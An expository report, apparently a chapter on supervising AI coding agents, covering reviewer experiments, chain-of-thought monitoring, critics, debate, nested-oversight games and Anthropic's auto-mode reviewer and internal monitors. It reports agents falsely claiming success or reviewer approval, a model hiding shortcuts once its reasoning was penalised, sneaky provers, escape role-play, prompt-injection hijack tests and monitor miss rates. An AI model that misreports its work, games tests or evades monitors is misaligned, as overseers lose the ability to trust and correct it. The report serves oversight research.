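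The final design showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the original trace, by 0.85 standard deviations. These figures are imprecise because there were only 12 participants. Still, a supervisor who measured only reviewing time would think the new display was a clear success.

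Some errors don't show up in the trace. The agent looking for tuna recipes often failed to scroll down to the part of the page that listed more of them, and no description of what it read could reveal what it had missed. An explanation would have to list the places the agent didn't look, and the agent may lack the information to do so.

The false reports of success that surveyed developers complained of can be very common. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports results from 1,750 runs on 50 tasks. In these runs, one model submitted finished work every time but had solved the task in only 44% of cases, according to an external test.

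### Planted mistakes that pass the tests

The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* counted how many errors planted in a coding agent's work got past the people supervising it. Each of the 36 participants supervised only one agent and completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. Most rated their Python skills as intermediate. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect, a mistake that the checks don't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

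The experiment measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight was how confident participants felt and how thoroughly they thought they had checked. Behavioural oversight was what they visibly did, such as inspecting code or running extra tests. Effective oversight was whether they found and fixed the planted mistake.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
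| Merge overlapping class times | Merged back-to-back classes too | 8% | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members from their second class | 25% | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 33% | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Used a member's first request listed, not the earliest | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 50% | 3.83 |
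| Total each member's bill | Ignored refunds | 75% | 4.50 |

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The fix rate varied ninefold between tasks, while average confidence stayed around 4 out of 5. In 34 of the 43 cases where the participant did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

One likely reason is that people based their confidence on the code seeming plausible and the checks passing, which could happen whether the code was right or wrong. One participant said that when their own tests and the provided checks both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the less experienced were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

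Feedback improved participants' work but did not correct their confidence. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had performed. The share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of this. Their average confidence on those tasks went from 4.17 to 4.09.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks. But often they reran the example provided or asked the agent to check its own code, and neither was likely to expose the defect. To catch the billing error, for example, they could have entered a charge and an equal refund and seen whether the balance came to zero. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. In five they produced it but didn't recognise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

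These figures suggest that an agent's explanation could save the most work by listing each requirement with its test and pointing out any requirement the agent hadn't tested. The supervisor then wouldn't have to think of the refund case herself. The experiment didn't try this, since it never varied what the agent explained. An agent that overlooked refunds when writing the code may also overlook them when writing the tests, so the supervisor may want the tests to come from somewhere else.

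Time was a better guide to effective oversight than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable indicators. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the average rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed.

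A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. The tasks were also much shorter than real development work, and results varied widely between them, so any average detection rate depends heavily on which mistakes the experimenters choose.

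### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can train a model to write in a way that makes errors easier to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems where a program can check the final answer.

A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to judge whether they were correct. In some runs the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In others it played a "sneaky" role and was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. Including the sneaky solutions kept the verifier from learning to accept anything that sounded convincing.

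Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though only the small model had checked solutions during training. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones. The same training process can therefore make solutions clearer or make errors more persuasive, depending on what it rewards.

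Training for clarity also reduced accuracy. A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues called the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by training one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite the first model's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. The rewritten solution need not show how the first model found the answer, but as Fok and Weld's argument implies, it can still let a reader check whether the answer is right.

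All of this depends on training problems with known answers. For example, there is no known answer to whether a refund should use the exchange rate from the day of purchase until the shop chooses one. This kind of training is therefore better suited to showing that code follows a rule than to showing that the rule is what the supervisor wanted.

### Penalising a model for what it admits

For questions about an agent's conduct, a supervisor may have little to go on except the agent's own words. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, and this text can be revealing. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, found that a model reading a coding agent's reasoning was much better at catching it cheating on tests than one that saw only its actions and output. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

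That text is useful only while the model has no incentive to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) apply to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

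The model wasn't taking fewer shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. If shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were about 46 silent ones at the end for every 11 at the start. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems.

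Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The Google run concerned only reasoning written during the work, not reports written for the supervisor afterwards. But a similar pressure probably affects reports. If a company trains its agent on whether users accept the work, and users reject work whose report admits a problem, the agent can earn more approval by leaving the problem out. This complicates the earlier advice, drawn from Dewatripont and Tirole's model, that a supervisor should reject poorly explained work. She should demand evidence, but she should not penalize the agent more for admitting a fault than she would if she had found the same fault herself.

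It also limits how much an agent's own account can reduce the work of coordination. An agent can do most of the gathering and arranging of evidence, because the supervisor can test a sample refund without trusting the agent that prepared it. She can't safely rely on the agent to report its own misconduct, especially if its training punished such reports. For that she needs records the agent can't edit, such as a log of its commands and their results.

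The difficulty is then finding the few entries that matter in a long log. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests monitoring software on this task, using real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The software is given the session only up to the objection. It must identify the decision the user should have checked, such as deleting saved data while cleaning up, and the smallest set of entries needed to judge that decision.

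## Handing the checking to other AI systems

If software can pick out the log entries a supervisor needs to read, other software might read them for her. Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI to help people supervise work they could not check alone. It offers a third way to divide the work, in which a second AI system does most of the checking and the human supervises that checking.

One reason to use a separate checker is that agents sometimes falsely report success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, so a checker should send its verdict straight to the supervisor.

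### Critique, debate and decomposition

The simplest method is critique. After the agent finishes the new checkout, a separate system called a critic reads the change, runs its own tests and lists the faults it finds, ideally with a demonstration of each. If the critic reports that a partial refund in euros returns a cent too much, the developer can repeat the refund in a minute. She learns less from an empty list, because the critic may have missed something. She still has to confirm the faults on the list and decide how far to trust the critic about everything else.

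Debate adds a second AI system in case a single critic is wrong or misleading. The two systems take opposite sides of a question, such as whether the checkout ever refunds the wrong amount. One names a case where it does, the other replies, and they continue until the dispute narrows to something small, perhaps one line of code. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. The judge has to assess only the disputed point, but she relies on the debaters to focus on the right one.

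In recursive task decomposition, a person or an AI system divides a question, such as whether a store's checkout works, into smaller ones about prices, taxes and refunds, and divides those again until a person or a weaker model can answer each one. The system then combines the answers, level by level, to answer the original question. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of nested supervision as a way to oversee coding agents.

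Decomposition still requires the human to answer some of the small questions and to make sure that together they cover the large one, which can be hard. Suppose one check confirms that each price converts to the nearest cent, and another confirms that the order total converts correctly. If three items each convert to 3.333 euros, both checks pass, but the receipt is wrong because it lists three prices of 3.33, which add up to 9.99, beside a total of 10.00.

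### Human judges with AI help

In early experiments, all three methods helped people, within limits. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books.

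In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic model to find bugs in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the person mainly helped by throwing out false alarms.

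Researchers usually tested debate by asking people to judge answers to questions about a story they could not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had human debaters who knew the story argue for opposite answers. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

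Much of that gain may have come from the debaters quoting a text that the judges couldn't see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges. Debate clearly beat unaided judging on questions where only the debaters could see the text, but the results were mixed where judges and debaters had the same information. A developer can open the code but lacks the time or understanding to check it, a problem these experiments tested less directly.

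### When the checker is weaker than the worker

Nobody can count on having a trustworthy checker as capable as the newest agent. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well oversight works when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. Language models played four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tried to defeat an opponent, the Houdini. In Debate, the Guard was the judge. In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify one hidden killer. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini planted a hidden fault in a short program and the Guard inspected the program. In Wargames, a role-play narrated by a third model, the Guard tried to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping.

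Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. A lead of 400 points means the stronger side should win about 10 games in 11. Each model had a score for general ability, taken from a public website where people compare chatbots' answers. It also had separate scores for playing Guard and Houdini in each game.

They then estimated how well nested oversight would work. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the trusted checker for an even stronger one. Adding steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed.

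Suppose the final system is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill to either role. By the formula, the overseer succeeds 15% of the time if it checks the final system directly. With one model in between, each of the two steps succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With two models in between, each step succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time.

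| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Success of nested oversight across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improved, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, fault-planters faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly at all | 9.4% |

These success rates are low, and they fall further when the system under oversight is stronger still. However, they apply to systems that are trying to beat the overseer, and an honest mistake in a checkout isn't deliberately hidden. The games also only roughly resemble real work. No human judged them, the planted faults were often obvious to people, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from doing it. Better models won more often at Backdoor Code because their altered programs were more likely to work, and the faults were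 no harder to spot.

The variation between games is more useful than any one rate because it suggests that designers should look for ways of checking in which extra ability helps the checker more than the system it checks. Debate had that property on three of the four question sets Engels and colleagues tried. But their version assumes that the debaters oppose each other, and two capable systems might instead cooperate to mislead the judge.

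### What a critic costs

For ordinary coding work, a cheap critic can improve what a more expensive agent produces. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent. They tested seven coding models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench, which involves command-line work, and SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing real software. The same model was the critic throughout, and its output cost less than that of six of the seven agents.

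When left alone, the agents ran a recognisable check after editing files and before their next edit only 6% to 14% of the time. The table compares four ways to get more checking, with costs given as multiples of the cost without the added check.

| Arrangement | Terminal-Bench: points gained | Cost | SWE-bench Verified: points gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent at the start to verify its work | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
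| Remind it while it works | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Reject its attempt to finish and make it continue | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Have a separate critic review the result | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

Having the agent recheck its own work was expensive and sometimes harmful. In one run, the agent left test material in the finished product while rechecking and failed a task that it had passed without the recheck. The critic could inspect and test the work but not change it, and it often tried cases the agent hadn't thought of. When one agent rewrote an old accounting program, all its own comparisons of the old and new versions passed. The critic then tested a subtraction with a negative result and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the old one didn't. The agent reproduced the fault and fixed it.

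Zhang and colleagues also tried more critics and more rounds of review on Terminal-Bench. Without a critic, the agents in this comparison solved 56.8% of tasks.

| Review | Tasks solved | Total cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

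Four critics working in parallel cost less than one critic working for four rounds because the agent revises its work only once, after the critics have pooled their findings. The critics cost about the same in both cases, $0.14 per trial, but the agent's own work cost $0.48 with parallel critics and $0.63 with four rounds, because it had to resume the job after each round.

Going from one critic to four adds $0.15 per trial and raises the share of tasks solved by 3.1 percentage points, or about $5 for each extra task solved. Going from four critics to four rounds adds another $0.15 for 0.3 points, or about $50 for each extra task, and with only a few dozen tasks, a difference that small may be due to chance. These figures are averages, and individual models differed. A second round raised one model's score from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowered another's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

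At the $60 an hour assumed earlier for the developer, four critics cost as much as about eight seconds of her time. But they do only part of her job. About a third of the tasks still failed after the most thorough review. The experiment measured how much of the work got fixed, but it did not test whether the critics could tell her which results were still wrong. The tasks also came with written requirements and automatic graders, so no critic had to work out what the user wanted.

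A critic doesn't necessarily do better if it knows more about how the agent worked. Giving the critic the full record of the agent's steps raised its cost by 29% to 43% with no consistent benefit. On a set of visual tasks, such as building a game, people who compared the results without knowing which was which more often preferred those produced when the critic had seen only the task and the changes. This fits the finding that people forgave wrong answers when they had read about a reasonable process, although Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the record misled their critics.

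Critics can also review work before it is finished. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub runs one, nicknamed Rubber Duck, after the agent has planned, after a complex implementation, and after it has written tests but before it runs them. A fault in a plan usually takes less work to fix than the code built on it.

### From approval prompts to an automated reviewer

Besides looking for poor work, as critics do, an automated reviewer can decide whether an agent may take a particular action, a decision that approval prompts have left to users. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

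Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with review by a language model. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later. Everything else, such as running a command or fetching a web page, goes to the model unless the user has already allowed it with a narrow rule.

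The reviewer's fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

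| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms. The main reason to do so is the limit of 20 blocks. With a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing dangerous would reach the limit after about 235 reviewed actions and interrupt its user. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. The alarm research gives another reason, that people learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, but it applies less here because a false alarm normally goes to the agent, which tries something else.

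The 17% miss rate is based on 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history, so the reviewer has to guess what the user meant, just as the agent does.

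Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also showed approval fatigue, with their refusal rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

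Asking people as well would have blocked almost no additional commands. Testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that testers approved. Together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone, but a person would have had to answer every prompt.

The comparison somewhat favors auto mode, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. In an earlier account, Anthropic said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The study shows that auto mode works better than approving actions out of habit, which seems to be what most approval had become. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems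 themselves.

Anthropic's other evidence is mixed in quality. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode through instructions hidden in material the models read, and none succeeded. But with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts against the newest models succeeded, so the test is much stronger evidence about the models than about the reviewer.

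Tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, are more informative about the reviewer. Apollo inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses, these rates don't measure how often the reviewer misses attacks in everyday use, but Anthropic can use the results to fix those weaknesses.

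Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that the problem of hidden instructions is solved. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. This leaves less to check but also limits what the agents can do.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. By the fan-out formula, a developer could then run nearly nine times as many agents, if each agent's work stayed acceptable between interruptions. The reviewer doesn't establish that the work is acceptable, because it blocks dangerous actions and would not catch an ordinary bug such as a checkout that rounds refunds wrongly.

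### Monitoring 30,000 agents at once

Anthropic also uses automated monitors on the agents that work inside the company. In September 2026, it published figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* so that outsiders could judge how well AI companies oversee their own agents. Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), gives the main numbers for August. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform alone. Monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, or one in 50,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

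That is at most one human review a week for every 600 agents running at any moment. No system based on approval prompts could operate with anywhere near so little human review. Whether this is good oversight depends on what the monitors miss, which these figures can't show. Full coverage means that a monitor examined every action, but it may not have recognised the harmful ones. The block rate of 0.002% could be so low because the agents almost never misbehave or because the monitors miss nearly all misbehaviour.

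People can't settle the question by sampling. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 50,000 permitted actions were harmful, they would have to inspect about 150,000 at random and find nothing wrong, which would take nearly 58 years at 50 a week. A more practical method is to plant known misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitors catch. Park's summary therefore lists two requirements for outside verification: a published detection rate for known failures and independent attempts to defeat the monitors. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

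### Where machine reviewers fall short

Machine reviewers are much better at checking things they can test, such as whether a program writes a stray minus sign, than at judging which of two ideas is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was stronger. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% is only just distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

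Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored below it. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable agent will be a better judge of research. The human score is also far from perfect, and where experts often disagree, some of the models' errors may reflect a question with no clear answer.

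Adding agents to a team doesn't necessarily add checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) examines why groups of agents working on software and consulting tasks can act less safely than one agent alone. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Dewatripont and Tirole cite experiments in which people similarly thought less about a message when they knew that others were also evaluating it.

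Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help these teams, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. This is compatible with the success of parallel critics in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because each critic started afresh with checking as its only job. An agent mainly trying to finish its own part of the work may assume that someone else will check.

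### The work that stays with people

Someone has to set the standards that the reviewer applies. Auto mode comes with more than 20 rules about what to block, but by default it trusts only the project the user is working on. A company has to specify which other servers and services belong to it and which exceptions it will allow. It can also forbid some actions, whatever an individual user asks for. Most of this work happens once and applies to every agent, so it grows much more slowly than the number of agents. But the rules need updating, and a mistake in a shared rule affects every agent at once.

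People also have to audit the reviewer. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in large companies, argues that an oversight system must itself be measured because it can otherwise fail unnoticed. It proposes recording whether people respond to escalated cases in time, how well they do in drills that require them to override an agent, and how good the decisions at approval points are. A company could also measure the share of planted faults that the reviewer catches. AI systems could prepare and score most of such an audit, but a person still has to choose what it covers and decide whether the results are good enough. That person needs some results that don't pass through the system being audited.

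People are left to decide disputed cases, including actions that the reviewer keeps blocking and the agent keeps proposing, faults that one critic reports and another denies, and questions that no rule covers. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that agents propose changes and accountable humans make the final decision on any that alter an earlier decision or an agreement between parts of a system. It argues that people can then keep up with faster agents, because few of the many individual changes need such a decision. People reject plans much more often than prompts, which suggests that they use their judgement when given a real decision.

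It is hard to recognise when a change involves a decision. The agent's edits to the shop's tax module looked like any others. Auto mode would not have stopped them, because it lets edits inside a project go ahead without review. A critic comparing the result with the developer's instructions might have flagged that the agent had changed the tax rules in response to a request about currencies, but only after the work was done.

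## How the work is divided in practice

The developer caught the edits to the tax module only because she opened the agent's log and read along. Records from deployed agents show how often supervisors step in like this, how much they leave to the agent, and how they spend their time.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

When Anthropic published its study of agent autonomy in February 2026, Claude Code asked users for approval by default. With that default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users could not start a large task and walk away. They could instead turn on full auto-approval, which let Claude act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%.

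More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts with the user's message and ends when Claude stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a single change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. People who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse an action before it happens.

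Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The study's figures on experience cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

The share of turns that people interrupt is also a poor guide to how closely they watch if some turns contain more work than others. Suppose a new user's turn contains 5 actions and an experienced user's contains 12. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the new user interrupts 10 times per 1,000 actions and the experienced user only 7.5 times.

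Most of this supervision was a back-and-forth, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January. The growth was steady across model releases, so people were probably also letting existing models do more. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In an earlier study of its engineers, Anthropic (2025) found that Claude had gone from taking about 10 actions between human inputs to about 20.

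Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, but it could see each action only in isolation. A person seemed to have some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Supervision therefore decreases as tasks get more complex, perhaps because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one. Both percentages are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a human where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

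### Whether the agent asks at the right time

In Claude Code, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more often as tasks got harder, but their interruptions rose more slowly than Claude's questions and remained less common. The agent therefore already initiates many of the pauses for human input.

At many of these stops, the agent needs the person's access more than her judgement. Claude stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases and to request missing passwords or permissions in another 12%. A supervisor could prevent some of these stops by giving the agent the tools and credentials it needs at the start, although wider access also increases the damage a mistake can do.

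Users' reasons for interrupting Claude are just as mixed. In 17% of cases, the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. In another 5%, the user changed the requirements. So a high interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that supervisors are catching many mistakes.

The study counted the times Claude stopped but had no record of when it should have stopped, so it can't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Suppose 1,000 turns on easy tasks contain 10 points where the supervisor would want a question, and Claude asks at 8 of them. Suppose 1,000 turns on hard tasks contain 100 such points, and Claude asks at 20. Claude then asks two and a half times as often on the hard tasks, but the share of necessary questions it asks falls from 80% to 20%.

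Anthropic notes that features such as Plan Mode may also affect the counts. A better test would have people mark where they would have wanted a question, without seeing where Claude stopped, and then compare their marks with Claude's stops.

### What the supervisor needs to know

In the coding sessions that Anthropic studied in June 2026, people on average made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions, but the split varied widely. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users kept over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

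People who know the subject better also hand over more work at a time. The study rated each user's expertise at the specific task, which need not involve knowing how to code. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert at writing a bookkeeping script if she can tell Claude exactly which rules it must follow. A novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. At 250 words a minute, the novice's output takes less than three minutes to read and the expert's takes about 13.

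Experts also succeeded more often, though a moderate level of knowledge brought most of the benefit. A session counted as a "verified success" if a model judged that the user had succeeded and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

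Part of this relationship may come from how the study measured expertise. It judged expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, and sessions with more verification are more likely to contain the hard evidence needed for verified success. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind, value and subject to account for differences between tasks, but that doesn't remove this overlap. However, novices also did worse on a looser measure that didn't require hard evidence, with at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for users with more expertise. The gap is therefore probably real, but smaller than it appears on the strict measure.

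This suggests that the best supervisor for the online shop's checkout might be someone who understands refunds and exchange rates, even if she writes little code. But the study didn't track whether people later used the code, so we can't tell from it whether such a supervisor would miss a security hole.

### Six agent hours for every human hour

Anthropic's workforce is an early example of agents outnumbering the people who direct them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the agents in employees' interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1.

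Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), explains how the study counted hours. Human hours are the number of employees multiplied by a 40-hour week. Agent hours include the time of subagents, which an agent starts for parts of a job, so ten subagents working for an hour add ten hours. The count leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, which suggests that shorter waits count as agent work. The study's result therefore doesn't mean that each employee had six agents running all day.

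An agent that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 human working weeks of 40 hours. A ratio of six to one therefore equals about 1.4 agents running around the clock for each employee. If employees work 50 hours a week, the ratio falls to 4.8 to one.

The ratio also excludes agents that run without an employee directly starting a session. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees. At six to one, that would mean about 5,000 interactive agents working at an average moment. If that figure is comparable with the 30,000 agents active at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August, most of Anthropic's agents were working outside the sessions the study measured.

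### Agents that spend most of their time waiting

Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. But what the 80% means depends on whether it includes nights, weekends and lunch breaks. A developer who leaves a session open from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. adds 15 hours of waiting, even if the agent had nothing left to do.

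SyFI TraceLab, from the University of Washington, analyses a public collection of coding sessions with Claude and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It defines a wait as the time between a user's message and the previous event in the session. The median wait was about 86 seconds, and nine in ten were under about 15 minutes. But one in a hundred lasted more than 11 hours, and the longest was about 31 days. Only about 1 in 20 waits lasted more than an hour, but these made up roughly 90% of the total waiting time.

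Waiting took up about 90% of session time with Claude and 94% with Codex. The table shows these shares when the longer waits are excluded from both waiting time and session time.

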